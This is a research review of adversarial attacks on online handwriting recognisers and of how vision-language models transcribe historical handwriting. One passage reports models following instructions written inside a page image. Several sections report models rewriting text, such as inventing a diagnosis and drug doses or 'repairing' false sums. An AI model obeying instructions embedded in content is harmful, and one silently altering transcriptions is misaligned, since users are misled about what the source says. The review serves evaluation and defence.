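Suppose a straight stroke has points at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Inserting a point at 1 and deleting the one at 6 gives 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, which draws the same line. But the second, third and fourth points have moved by 1, 2 and 2, a total of 5. If ten more points with the same spacing lay between the two edits, each would also move by 2, and the total would rise to 25. Under an image-style budget, this would therefore count as a large change even though the drawing looks the same.

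Dynamic time warping (DTW) is a more suitable measure. It lets one point match several points in the other trajectory and finds the cheapest matching:

C(i, j) = d(xᵢ, zⱼ) + min{C(i − 1, j), C(i, j − 1), C(i − 1, j − 1)}

Here d is the distance between two points, and C(i, j) is the lowest cost of matching the first i points of one trajectory with the first j of the other. In the example, the cost is 3 no matter how many points lie between the edits.

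Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, recommend using dynamic time warping (DTW) to limit how far an adversarial example may differ from the original. They argue that a limit on point-by-point distance can admit examples that truly belong to another class. But they also prove that, at the same numerical limit, DTW admits every example the point-by-point measure does, and more. Switching to DTW can therefore exclude those examples only if the tester also lowers the limit.

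Deleting points from a curve changes the drawing because the line then runs straight between the remaining points. On a circle of 50 evenly spaced points, deleting one moves the line by less than 1% of the radius, while deleting ten neighbouring points flattens that part of the circle by about 23%. The number of edits therefore matters greatly, but Tamura and colleagues do not state the cap they used. An earlier attack on sketches, in *What Sketch Explainability Really Means for Downstream Tasks* (2024), also deletes points, and its budget is the number of points removed.

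### Results on Unipen digits

Tamura and colleagues built every attack against a small convolutional network, then tested each altered character once on each of three other models: a slightly deeper convolutional network, an LSTM and a Transformer. The table gives percentage accuracy on the 1,300 test digits.

| Attack | Attacked network | Deeper network | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
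| None | 98.9 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.2 |
| Iterative gradient | 10.9 | 72.9 | 93.9 | 91.3 |
| Smoothed gradient | 67.5 | 71.2 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.69 | 93.9 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| Temporal editing | 25.5 | 58.2 | 70.2 | 68.8 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misreading. It nearly always succeeds against the network it was built on, which then reads just nine digits correctly, but it makes the Transformer misread only about 14 digits that it had read correctly. Temporal editing causes fewer errors in the attacked network but far more in the others. It makes the Transformer misread about 30% of the digits it had read correctly.

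The first column of figures applies if the attacker has a copy of the recogniser, for instance one extracted from a note-taking app. It is also relevant to a developer who wants to know the worst case, which is the 0.69% figure rather than the 25.5%. The Transformer's 68.8% applies if an outsider can only prepare examples on a substitute model and submit them once. Tamura and colleagues did not cover an attacker who submits many versions and learns from the answers.

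The smoothed-gradient attack averages the gradient over neighbouring points, so these points tend to move together. Of the image-style attacks, it did the most harm to the LSTM and the Transformer. On lower-case letters, it even did more harm than temporal editing to the deeper convolutional network, reducing accuracy to 68.9% compared with 70.5%, a difference of only about 20 letters.

The comparison puts Carlini-Wagner at a disadvantage. The attack's confidence setting determines how far the wrong answer must lead the right one before the search accepts an example. Tamura and colleagues set it to zero, so the search accepts examples that barely fool one network. A higher setting would probably make the examples transfer better but the changes more visible. Temporal editing also stops at the first misreading, so the setting can't fully explain the gap, but the gap might well be narrower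 in a fairer comparison.

The test favours all the attacks in another respect, because the substitute and the unseen models were trained on the same dataset. Baronov and colleagues recommend using the same training data for a successful transfer attack. A company's recogniser, trained on private data, might be harder to fool.

In an earlier study, *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series* (2020), white-box attacks on a convolutional network produced 850 adversarial examples from the PenDigits dataset, while black-box attacks produced 129. The white-box changes were also about twice as large by mean squared error, which explains some of the gap. But against a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses DTW, black-box attacks produced more examples than white-box attacks (293 versus 123).

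### Chinese characters

CASIA-OLHWDB 1.1 has a much larger test set, with 224,559 samples of 3,755 Chinese characters. Here the unseen convolutional network had as many convolutional layers as the attacked one, but some of them had fewer filters. Temporal editing lowered the unseen convolutional network's accuracy from 94.8% to 52.5%, the LSTM's from 96.5% to 53.6% and the Transformer's from 96.3% to 47.9%.

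The paper's text describes the smoothed-gradient attack as the strongest competitor to temporal editing, leaving the three models at about 90%, 94% and 94% accuracy. In the results table, however, it is the weakest of the seven competing attacks on all three models. The strongest competing attack on the convolutional network is Carlini-Wagner, which leaves it at 74.4%, although the text describes that attack as consistently the least effective on unseen models. Temporal editing therefore leads by 22 points on the convolutional network, not 37. It still leads by at least 36 points on the LSTM and the Transformer, so the main result holds.

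The text also claims that temporal editing transfers best between two convolutional networks. On CASIA it hurt the Transformer most, and on lower-case letters it hurt the LSTM most.

A more serious doubt is that some of temporal editing's lead could come from a looser limit. For CASIA, Tamura and colleagues cut the limit on the gradient attacks from 0.1 to 0.03, but they report no matching cut for temporal editing.

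Pen lifts raise another problem. Most Chinese characters have several strokes, and the researchers removed the markers between them and joined the strokes into one sequence. The attack protects only the first and last points of the whole character, so it can delete the endpoint of a stroke in the middle of the character. It can also insert a point in the gap between two strokes, where the pen never touched the surface. A recogniser that tracks pen lifts would need a rule for such points.

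### How much the drawing changes

Tamura and colleagues compared how the characters looked by drawing the original and altered trajectories as 64-by-64-pixel images and calculating their structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. On digits, temporal editing scored 0.746, Carlini-Wagner scored slightly higher at 0.760, and the other six attacks scored between 0.52 and 0.58. Temporal editing scored highest on both capital and lower-case letters, at about 0.81 for each.

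These scores support the claim that editing distorts writing less than most added noise does, but they do not show that people would overlook the change or still read the same character. Tamura and colleagues did not test human readers and leave this to future work. Pixel scores are an unreliable substitute because closing a small gap may turn one letter into another while changing few pixels, whereas a harmless two-pixel shift of a thin stroke changes many.

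The pixel distances suggest that the drawings change more than the idea of editing time implies. The average L2 distance for digits is 14.3. If black is 1 and white is 0, which the paper does not specify, this is equivalent to fully changing about 204 pixels, and a thinly drawn digit may have only a few hundred black pixels.

The pattern of errors supports the same conclusion. The digits easiest to attack were 6, 8 and 9, which all have loops, and the nines tended to be classified as ones or sevens. A nine that loses enough points from its loop starts to look like a one or a seven, and a person might misread it too. But some characters changed class after a single insertion and deletion, and these look almost identical to the originals. They are the most convincing examples in the study, but the researchers do not say how many there were.

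Choosing the points to edit by the size of the loss gradient instead spread the edits more evenly along the character. Similarity on digits rose to 0.849, but accuracy also rose, from 25.5% to 64.6% for the attacked network and from 70.2% to 88.8% for the LSTM. Much of the attack's strength may therefore depend on bunching the deletions together, which also bends the line. The study has no control with the same number of edits at random positions, which would show how much the search itself contributes.

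### Resampling at equal distances

Many systems for pen input resample a trajectory before recognising it, placing new points at a fixed spacing along the drawn line. The result depends on the path, not on when the pen reached each point.

This should undo much of temporal editing. In the straight-line example, the edited points 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 would become 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 again. Midpoints inserted on a curve would also disappear, because they lie on lines already in the trajectory. The only remaining changes would be corners cut by deletions.

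Nobody seems to have tested the attack on a recogniser that resamples its input. Tamura and colleagues kept the number of points constant so that any model could take the edited characters without interpolation, and they fed the characters in directly. Their results therefore apply to a recogniser that accepts the attacker's points as they are. A product that resamples its input might be almost immune, but it might not be if flattened curves cause most of the errors.

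The experiment would only require training the recognisers on evenly spaced points, resampling the edited digits the same way and testing again. If the Transformer's accuracy recovered from 68.8% to nearly 98%, changes in timing would explain almost all of the damage, whereas if it hardly moved, changes in shape would explain it. Testing an image recogniser on the drawn characters would provide a second check, because images contain no timing information.

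Resampling discards the speed of the pen, which may help to identify some characters. An attacker who knew about the resampling could also choose deletions that change the shape. Those changes would survive resampling, but a reader would be most likely to notice them.

### Defences

The two published defences closest to this problem both date from 2024, before temporal editing existed. In *Test Time Augmentation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting*, Yamashita and Iwana showed that image-style attacks work on pen trajectories and proposed a defence that transforms the input. Such defences generally make several altered copies of each input, run the recogniser on all of them and combine the answers. An attack tuned to one exact set of coordinates may fail on most of the copies. For image classifiers, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-Time Transformation Ensembling*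 reports consistent gains against a range of strong attacks, without retraining.

Yamashita and Iwana followed it in December 2024 with a defence for time series in general. It uses time warping, which stretches some parts of a sequence and compresses others. Kyushu University's list of Iwana's publications, updated in late November 2026, contains no newer defence, and Tamura and colleagues leave defences against their attack to future work.

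Time warping looks like a natural defence because it changes the same property that temporal editing exploits. A recogniser trained on unevenly timed characters might rely less on any single point. However, randomly warping an edited character does not restore its deleted points, so it could add a second distortion. As with image defences, tests should also include an attacker who knows how the defence works.

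## General-purpose vision-language models on unfamiliar handwriting

A vision-language model is a large general-purpose model that takes images and text and answers in text. To use one as a recogniser, you send it a picture of a page with an instruction, called a prompt, such as "transcribe the handwritten text". You don't need to train it on lines from the collection or mark the lines on the page first. These models are autoregressive and trained on vast amounts of text, so they learn far more about language than a recogniser trained on a few thousand lines.

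Vision-language models also make it harder to know whether a cross-dataset test uses unseen data. In an error matrix, the tester chooses the source dataset and so knows that it doesn't include the target. But companies disclose little about the training data of their models, and collections such as IAM and Bentham have been on the web for years. A "zero-shot" result means only that the tester supplied no examples. The tester has to argue separately that the model did not train on the collection.

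### Progress on English and French

In the supplement to their 336-case study, Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza tested three early models, LLaVA 1.6, Kosmos-2 and InstructBLIP, on the same seven collections. The models did poorly, with CERs from 74.9% to 95.3%. On every collection, a small specialised recogniser trained on a different collection did better.

Much stronger models were available by then. Crosilla, Klic and Colavizza (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Handwritten Text Recognition*, tested eight October 2024 models on whole pages. They prompted each model to keep the line breaks, ignore printed text and leave spelling and grammar uncorrected. They compared the results with ready-made recognisers from Transkribus, a widely used transcription platform. The table gives the CER in per cent for three of the eight models.

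| Collection | Transkribus | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAM (modern English) | 9.13 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 2.30 |
| RIMES (modern French) | 10.71 | 1.69 | 1.63 | 6.47 |
| Bentham (English, 18th–19th century) | 7.07 | 16.62 | 10.97 | 8.01 |
| LAM (Italian, 18th century) | 25.94 | 33.53 | 20.55 | 28.76 |
| Leopardi (Italian, 19th century) | 37.23 | 36.34 | 26.43 | 37.07 |
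| ICDAR 2017 (German, French and Italian, 19th century) | 14.40 | 60.98 | 41.19 | 58.00 |
| READ 2016 (German, 15th–19th century) | 40.63 | 80.20 | 71.17 | 76.37 |

Crosilla and colleagues used lenient scoring. They removed most punctuation and adjusted each output to the length of the true text, which limits how much overlong output can worsen the score.

A model could also have copied printed text in the IAM test, because each form has a printed copy of the passage above the handwriting and Crosilla and colleagues mention no cropping. Gutteridge, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Judge a Book by Its Cover*, cropped out the printed text, and GPT-4o still had a CER of only 0.92%, compared with 6.51% for PyLaia, which was trained on IAM.

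Accuracy on historical English improved next. *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which general models had CERs of 5–7% on English manuscripts from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, Humphries (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, had a CER of 1.67% and a WER of 4.42% on about 10,000 words from the same period. Excluding errors in capitals and punctuation, which are often ambiguous in old documents, the figures were 0.69% and 1.33%. Professional transcribers guarantee a CER of 1% on legible text. Humphries roughly estimates the WER of specialised programs without further training at 20%, but this figure does not come from the same pages. In *Gemini as Transcriber?*, a documentary editor who tried Gemini 3 Pro on archival letters also judged it very good.

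### Other languages and older scripts

In the table, READ 2016 is as hard for general models as for specialised recognisers trained on other collections. Claude's 71% error rate is close to the 75% of the best specialised recogniser in the 336-case study, although page and line tests are not strictly comparable. Reading the lines in the wrong order doesn't explain the errors, because 92% of the words are still wrong when word order is ignored. DRA-HTR did far better, at 16.59%.

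*CHURRO* (2025) tested models on historical documents on a much larger scale, with nearly 100,000 pages from 155 collections in 46 language groups. Its scores measure similarity to the true text, where 100% is a perfect match. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model at the time, scored 80.9% on print and 63.6% on handwriting. The paper's own model, also called CHURRO, is a small vision-language model trained further on these collections, and it scored 70.1% on handwriting. This result shows the value of training on similar pages, but it doesn't show that CHURRO generalises better than Gemini, because CHURRO's training and test pages came from the same group of collections.

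Similarly, *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) found that no ready-made model could usefully transcribe the medieval English court rolls in its test set. A CTC recogniser trained for the task had a WER of 21%, which a simple model of word pairs lowered to 18%. Correction by Gemini 3 Pro lowered it to 12%, with a CER of 3.8%, though it made the transcription of one roll worse. Gemini's knowledge of language thus helped once a specialised recogniser had read most of the letters.

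Newer models have replaced all the general-purpose models in these tests and may well do better. So far, the very low error rates are only for English and modern French, so an archive with other material can't assume that they apply.

### Testing for contamination

A handwriting test is contaminated if the model trained on the test material, either the page images with their transcriptions or only the text, for example from a printed edition. The text alone can help, because a model that has memorised a passage needs to recognise only a few words to supply the rest.

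Crosilla and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised the text. They hid three words on each of 100 pages, gave the models the remaining text without the image, and asked for the missing words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied 27 of the 300 words and GPT-4o supplied 17. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had not been trained on the collections.

The hidden-word test gives only limited evidence of whether a model trained on these pages. The study has no baseline for how many words a model could guess from context alone, so the few correct answers are hard to interpret. More importantly, training on a page may help a model read that writer's hand without enabling it to recall a particular word. Claude recovered none of the 15 hidden words from IAM, yet IAM was one of the two collections it read best. This could mean that it reads modern handwriting well, or that it trained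 on IAM images without memorising the text.

Specialised recognisers can have the same problem. Crosilla and colleagues point out that earlier Transkribus models were trained on Bentham, so the platform's 7.07% on that collection may be a result on material used in training.

Unpublished pages are a better safeguard. Gutteridge and colleagues photographed 161 previously unscanned pages from the archive of the Malvern Hills Trust, a British charity. For printed Russian books of the eighteenth century, *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) used pages that had never been published or transcribed by software and kept them offline. In *OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026), Guo, Zhang and Jiang combined public collections with more than 31,000 new images of Chinese students' work. They warn that large models may have trained on the public collections, and treat the students' pages as a test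 that models are less likely to have seen.

New pages lose this protection once researchers release them so that others can check the results, as Gutteridge and colleagues did, because later models can train on them. Sending pages to a company's server may also expose them, depending on the terms of service. Transcribing the pages can introduce a different bias. Gutteridge and colleagues used GPT-4o for a first draft and corrected it by hand, so any errors they missed became part of the reference text and would count in GPT-4o's favour.

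Another option is to use pages that an archive transcribed after the model's training ended. A project that publishes transcriptions every month could supply a new test for each model. The tester has to check that no earlier edition of the text exists, since the model may already have seen the text of a well-known letter, even if the transcription is new. Companies also update models without renaming them, so the tester should record the exact version and the date of the test.

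A third approach compares famous collections with obscure ones. If a model reads the famous one better, it may have trained on it, but the famous one may simply be more legible. A specialised recogniser whose training data include neither collection can serve as a control. Let V be the vision-language model, S the specialised recogniser and E the error of each:

excess gap = [E(V, obscure) − E(V, famous)] − [E(S, obscure) − E(S, famous)]

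If V has errors of 12% and 4%, and S has errors of 40% and 35%, their gaps are 8 and 5 points, so the excess gap is 3 points. A clearly positive excess gap over many pairs of collections would suggest contamination. An excess gap on one pair would be weak evidence, because pages that are difficult for one model may not be difficult for the other.

Altering the text is a more direct test. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) changes test images so that the right answer changes too, then checks whether the score falls. One model that the researchers deliberately trained on a set of test questions scored 71.6% on the originals and 38.9% on the altered versions. For handwriting, volunteers could copy out famous and obscure passages with a few words changed in each. A model that restored the original words more often in the famous passages would be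 relying on memory.

*WildHandBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a restoration. It includes a handwritten copy of a famous poem by the eleventh-century Chinese poet Su Shi, and the copy's wording differs in places from the standard text. Gemini 3.1 Pro returned the standard wording in several of these places. A human reader copied the unusual wording and put question marks where the characters were illegible.

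### Errors that look right

The poem shows how knowledge of language can cause an error, and another example in the same study is more serious. A doctor had written a diagnosis of acute mesenteric lymphadenitis, acute enteritis and terminal ileitis. Gemini 3.1 Pro transcribed the first two as diverticulitis and polyps of the colon. Where the doctor had written only that the patient should continue the oral medication, the model named two drugs and gave a dose for one. The human reader couldn't read most of the diagnosis either, but left question marks.

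CER counts a question mark in place of a character as one substitution, the same as an invented character. A user can see that a question mark needs checking, but an invented diagnosis looks like a finished transcription.

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how often such errors occur. For each wrong stretch of text, they used a separate language model to check whether the wrong version was more probable than the true one. If it was, they counted the error as driven by knowledge of language. By this measure, such errors made up 63–91% of the mistakes of 18 models, but only 49% of human readers' mistakes.

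Most of that difference comes from tables and formulas. On ordinary text, the figure is 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 67% for people, and several models score lower than people. For formulas, the researchers suspect that harmless differences in notation inflate the models' figures. The measure also counts ordinary visual mistakes that happen to produce a more common word. It therefore doesn't show that models guess more than people do when reading plain handwriting.

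Humphries found milder errors in the English records. Gemini 3 Pro made 139 errors, not counting those in capitals and punctuation. Humphries compared its output with transcriptions by Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 and checked every place where either differed from it, which caught 106 of the errors. In the other 33 cases, all three models gave the same wrong text.

About a third of these shared errors were corrected or modernised spellings, such as "Moose" for the writer's "Mooss". Another third involved page numbers and damaged words, and three were misread dates or numbers. Humphries found no invented passages. This differs sharply from the medical example, probably because the English records were more legible to the models.

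*Quid est VERITAS?* reports that in a test of 12 models on eighteenth-century Russian texts, some output was "over-historicised", or made to look older than the original.

Names are especially easy to get wrong because the surrounding words give few clues to the right spelling. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) examined transcriptions of 175 pages from Uruguay's military dictatorship, most of them typewritten. The archive is used in human rights investigations, where a wrong name can change whom a document is about. Yet replacing one five-letter surname with another on a page of 2,000 characters adds at most 0.25 percentage points to the CER.

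The corrections in that study were also inconsistent. The models were instructed to preserve the spelling, but Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas", a misspelling of the Spanish word for bees, and left "permamentes" unchanged. A historian who studies spelling could not tell from the output which forms were original.

### Handwritten sums with a wrong answer

Arithmetic allows a stricter test, because the tester knows which digit a model would output if it relied on context. In *DiploMat*, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026) built handwritten sums from recorded pen strokes, using a single writer's characters for each sum. Each false sum, such as 37 × 9 = 533, differs in one digit from a true one, here 37 × 9 = 333. If a model transcribes the false sum as the true one, they call this a repair.

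Some repairs happen by accident, since a model that often misreads 5 as 3 will sometimes turn 533 into 333. The researchers therefore estimated how often each model confuses each pair of digits. Let C(w, v) be the probability that it reads a written digit w as v. For a misreading that keeps the number of digits, the probability that it is an accidental repair is

q = [product of C(written digit, true digit)] / [1 − product of C(written digit, written digit)]

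Both products run over all the digits in the sum. The top line is the probability that random misreadings produce exactly the true sum, and the bottom line is the probability of at least one misreading. If a model reads every digit correctly 98% of the time and reads 5 as 3 in 0.5% of cases, then for 37 × 9 = 533

q = (0.005 × 0.98⁵) / (1 − 0.98⁶) ≈ 0.04

so about 4% of such misreadings should be repairs. Adding up q over a model's misreadings gives the expected number.

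Each model read 300 false sums three times. Nine of the ten open models made clearly more repairs than expected. Qwen3.5-4B made 72 repairs (8.0% of its readings), compared with 3.7 expected repairs. Among commercial models, GPT-6 Luna made 31 against 4.0 expected, and Claude Opus 5.5 made 11 against 1.6. GPT-6.1 Sol made 10 against 2.9, too few to establish whether it makes more repairs than expected.

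Illegible digits can't explain all of the repairs. In another test, the researchers placed the same image of a digit at the end of two sums, one that was true with the digit as written and one that would be true with a different digit. All ten open models wrote the different digit more often in the second sum, by 2 to 29 percentage points. When the prompt asked only for that digit, the difference was at most 4.4 points. When the prompt asked for the digit and then the whole sum in one reply, up to 13.7% of a model's replies for the second sum gave the digit as written and then changed it in the sum.

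When the models copied the same false sums from typed text, they corrected at most 0.7% of them, so they do not simply correct any false sum they copy. Four specialised recognisers of handwritten mathematics, which had no large-scale language training, made 3 corrections in 1,600 readings. Two human readers misread a few of 60 false sums, but never as the true sum.

The arithmetic context also helps the models. GPT-6.1 Sol transcribed 94.1% of true sums exactly but only 86.1% of false ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 transcribed 94.3% and 83.4%. Repairs account for only about one percentage point of each gap. Most of the rest may come from unclear digits that the models read correctly when the arithmetic supported them. A test with only correct sums would therefore overstate how well a model reads digits.

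Telling the models to copy exactly what was written, even if it was wrong, reduced repairs in all ten open models, but six still made clearly more than expected. Cutting out each symbol and having the models read it separately reduced repairs further, but exact transcription of true sums fell by at least 24 points.

These sums were artificial and neatly arranged. On photographs of handwritten solutions with a deliberate error, the open models repaired the error by writing the correct number in 7–32% of readings. As a control, the researchers counted how often the models wrote a different wrong number that was as far from the written one as the correct number was. This happened only three times, too few for the researchers to trust the control as a measure of chance. The result suggests that repairs are more common in realistic work, but it gives no reliable estimate of how many are accidental.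 If a teacher uses such a model for marking, each repair makes a wrong answer look right.

### Nonsense and altered words

The best tests with altered words use printed text. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered some words by scrambling their inner letters, replacing letters at random or swapping letters for similar-looking ones. They counted how often a system returned the original word instead of the one on the page.

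Qwen3.5-4B rewrote scrambled English words in 27% of cases, and olmOCR-2, a vision-language model specialised for documents, did so in 59%. Traditional text readers and Gemini 3 Flash never did, so a strong general model can read clearly printed words without rewriting them. Such a model may still rewrite unclear handwriting, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with the poem and the diagnosis.

Altered words can also affect how a model transcribes the text around them. In the same study, Qwen3-VL-4B made 7.3 times as many errors on the unaltered words of a page with scrambled words as on a clean page. Checking only the unusual words in a transcription would miss these errors.

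*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) found that DeepSeek-OCR misread "ayreadl" as "already", and random strings of letters as other meaningless strings. An archive with codes or unfamiliar place names may therefore get errors that don't look like words. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) separates two kinds of language knowledge in printed Greek and Arabic by using one set of pages with the words in the wrong order and another with the letters within words rearranged.

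No comparable test with handwritten nonsense words seems to exist, but one would be easy to make. Each volunteer could copy the normal and altered versions of a page by hand, and the tester could compare a model's errors on the two.

### Damaged pages and written instructions

Kawakatsu and Ishiyama repeated their test on damaged images. The evidence of repair became weaker under scan-like damage because the models made fewer repairs, although one might expect unclear digits to make them rely more on arithmetic. Seven of the ten open models were clearly above the expected number under scan-like damage, compared with nine under blur and eight under noise with image compression. These figures don't show how much the damage lowered overall accuracy, and there seems to be no published test of these models on handwriting with several kinds and levels of damage.

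Evidence from other kinds of text suggests that testing vision-language models on unfamiliar handwriting would reveal weaknesses. In *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025), people easily read distorted Chinese characters and overlapping English words that the tested models failed to read.

There also seems to be no published adversarial attack with a stated perturbation budget on these models' handwriting recognition. Outsiders cannot run white-box attacks on the commercial models, but they could try transfer attacks built on open models.

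General models can follow instructions that appear in an image, a weakness that ordinary recognisers lack. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) rendered test questions in a handwriting-style font and asked two open models to transcribe them. In 15 of 300 cases, the output followed an instruction in the image about how to answer the question. These images were not designed as an attack, but a writer could deliberately put such an instruction on the page to disrupt a transcription. The paper left the 15 cases out of its error rates, which is reasonable for measuring how well the models read the font but hides failures that would matter to a user.

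### Runaway output and repeated runs

A few failed pages can dominate a general model's mean CER, as with DeepSeek-OCR on blurred Devanagari. In the Uruguayan archive, Qwen 3.6 had a median CER of 1.72% but a mean of 11.17%. DocTR, a traditional text reader, had a median of 5.74% and a mean of 10.23%. Qwen was far better on a typical page but slightly worse on average. Some of the worst outputs omitted large parts of the page or kept repeating the same text, often after a long row of dots.

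In one line of *ATHAAR*, the medieval Arabic dataset, the scribe stretched a word with a long horizontal stroke. Gemini 3 Flash produced 4,037 characters for this line instead of 11, which raised its CER for the manuscript from 18.9% to 74.3%. *ATHAAR* removes such stretching marks before scoring, which gives a better picture of the other lines, but an archive would still have to find and correct the failed line.

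The same model can also return different text for the same page, because its output is partly random, to a degree set by a value called the temperature. Crosilla and colleagues set it to zero, which makes a model output the most probable next piece of text at each step. *ATHAAR* instead averages the error over three runs. An average is more reliable than the result of one run, but it doesn't show whether the errors fall on the same words each time.

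There is little evidence on this point. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama had the models read each sum once at temperature zero and twice at a higher temperature. Nine of the ten open models still made clearly more repairs than expected when only the temperature-zero readings were counted, so random sampling does not explain the repairs. GPT-6 Luna was unstable in a more basic way, since only 33.2% of its outputs for true sums had the form of a sum.

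Asking a model to check its own work has not reliably reduced errors. Crosilla and colleagues gave each model the image and its own transcription for three rounds of correction. GPT-4o's error on IAM fell from 1.75% to 1.39%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 1.75% to 8.55%. Humphries reports that having one recent model correct another's transcription tends to introduce as many errors as it removes.

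A result may become impossible to repeat once the model is withdrawn. A commenter on Humphries's post pointed out that Google had already shut down the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, the model behind the 1.67% error rate. An archive that transcribes a collection over several years may have to change models partway through, and should first test the new model on the same pages as the old one.

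## Estimating error on collections that have no transcriptions

An archive that has scanned a collection but transcribed none of it can't calculate a recogniser's CER on that collection, but it still has to decide whether to trust the output. How much error it can accept depends on the use. Pinche suggests in *Generic HTR Models for Medieval Manuscripts* that 85% accuracy may be enough for text mining, while preparing an edition requires about 95%.

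*Evaluation of HTR models without Ground Truth Material* (Ströbel, Clematide and colleagues, 2022) lists three ways to judge a recogniser's output: transcribe a sample, rely on the recogniser's confidence scores, or find some other measure that needs no transcriptions. An archive can also check how well general models have done on similar material.

### General models on unseen medieval manuscripts

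In *Handwritten Text Recognition for Documentary Medieval Manuscripts*, Torres Aguilar and Jolivet trained a CTC recogniser on about 105,000 lines of Latin and French. The lines came from the registers of Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris (the e-NDP corpus), a formulary, and seven cartularies (volumes of copied deeds), mostly from the HOME-Alcar corpus. They tested the model on three other cartularies and 30 pages of French royal registers from the Himanis project, all kept out of this training. They then fine-tuned the model by training it further on ten pages from each test source, and scored it again on other pages.

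Pinche ran a similar test in the CREMMALab project with Cortado, a model trained on medieval French manuscripts and early printed books. The test used four manuscripts that were not in its training data, with four pages of each for fine-tuning and one for testing. The table gives the CER in per cent, calculated as 100 minus the accuracy Pinche reports.

| Study | Test source | General model | After fine-tuning |
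|---|---|---|---|
| Torres Aguilar and Jolivet | Chartres cartulary | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Torres Aguilar and Jolivet | Nesle cartulary | 12.7 | 8.4 |
| Torres Aguilar and Jolivet | Pontigny cartulary | 14.2 | 9.7 |
| Torres Aguilar and Jolivet | Himanis registers | 17.1 | 10.4 |
| Pinche | Brussels 9232, French | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Pinche | Paris NAF 27401, French | 8.6 | 1.9 |
| Pinche | Arras 861, Latin | 16.1 | 7.2 |
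| Pinche | Paris fr. 777, French cursive | 17.2 | 1.1 |

These errors are far below the 54.4% average in the matrix by Pathirage and colleagues. The test manuscripts resemble the training material in region, period and usually language, and each project applied one set of transcription rules throughout. An archive can expect similar results only if its collection matches the training material as closely.

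Fine-tuning removed more of the error in Pinche's tests, possibly because the four training pages and the test page were in the same hand. The Himanis pages came from many volumes, so ten of them could not include every clerk's handwriting. Pinche's model also copied abbreviations as written, while the charter model had to expand them. With only one test page per manuscript, though, we can't tell how much the error varies from page to page.

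The charter study also shows that a held-out score on familiar sources is a poor guide to error on a new manuscript. An early version of the cursive model, trained on two manuscripts, had a validation accuracy of 93.5% and a CER of 29.6% on the unseen Nesle cartulary. With five training sources, validation accuracy barely changed, to 93.6%, but the CER on Nesle fell by almost half, to 15.6%.

A few pages from the target collection can improve accuracy more than many pages from elsewhere. After fine-tuning, a model trained on a quarter of the 1,575 training pages transcribed three of the four test sources more accurately than the general model trained on all of them. In Nesle, one scribe's "s" looked like an "l". Fine-tuning corrected the resulting misreadings, and that correction alone raised accuracy by nearly a percentage point.

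A model can have a high error rate even on manuscripts close in date and language to its training data. Clérice (2022), in *Ground-truth Free Evaluation of HTR*, cites a model trained on one fifteenth-century English manuscript. Its CER was 8.7% on that manuscript, 14% on another copy of the same text from the same decade, and 73.2% on a different text at most 20 years younger.

The software that cuts out the lines can matter as much. Pinche trained models on lines cut out by one platform and tested them on the same passages cut out by another. With the worst combination of settings, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 16.6%. An archive should check that its lines look like the model's training lines before attributing errors to the handwriting.

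The problem remains in more recent work. *TRIDIS* (Torres Aguilar, 2025) gathered almost 200,000 lines and set aside the most unusual ones as a test. In preliminary results, TrOCR had a CER of 9.1% on a random test set and 11.3% on the unusual lines. The method selects single lines, so other lines by the same scribe can remain in the training set. For manuscripts from outside the training collections, the paper gives a range of 15–25%.

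*When Simpler Is Better* (2026) reports a CER of 14.6% for a specialised TrOCR model on Latin manuscripts from CATMuS, a large medieval dataset. This is much lower than the CER of general models with over three billion parameters, but CATMuS is a common source of training data, so the test manuscripts may not have been new to the model. The recogniser with the lowest CER didn't lead to the best translations, partly because the scoring gave too little credit for expanding abbreviations.

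*Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* cites a recent evaluation that found ready-made medieval models far from a general solution but a good starting point for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning requires choosing settings, such as which layers to leave unchanged. Sharma, Flammini and Simonetta (2026), in *TrOCR for Medieval HTR*, reached about 8% CER on a thirteenth-century Italian manuscript and repeated their experiments on READ 2016. Some layer choices carried over, but combinations of them had to be tested again on the new collection, which requires transcriptions.

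### Predicting CER from the distance between collections

Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza tried to predict the CERs in their 336 cross-dataset cases without the target collection's transcriptions. They used each recogniser's size, its error and calibration on its own collection, and the visual and textual divergence between the two collections.

The predictions missed the true CER by 10.9 points on average. This number is labelled a mean squared error in a figure caption but a mean absolute error in the text. The text must be right, because a mean squared error of 10.9 would imply a typical miss of about 3.3 points, and fewer than 30% of the predictions were within 5 points of the true CER.

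According to the abstract, 70% of the predictions were off by less than 10 points, but according to the body of the paper, the share reaches 70% only at 10–15 points. On the more cautious reading, if the predicted CER is 40%, there is about a 70% chance that the true CER is between 25% and 55%.

For comparison, guessing the overall mean of 68% for every case would miss by about 17 points on average, according to the results in the paper's supplement. The predictor is better than that, and an archive could use it to predict that a model will fail on something like READ 2016. An archive couldn't use it to find out whether to expect 5% or 15%, because the predictor's average miss is as large as the gap between the easiest and hardest test sources in the charter study.

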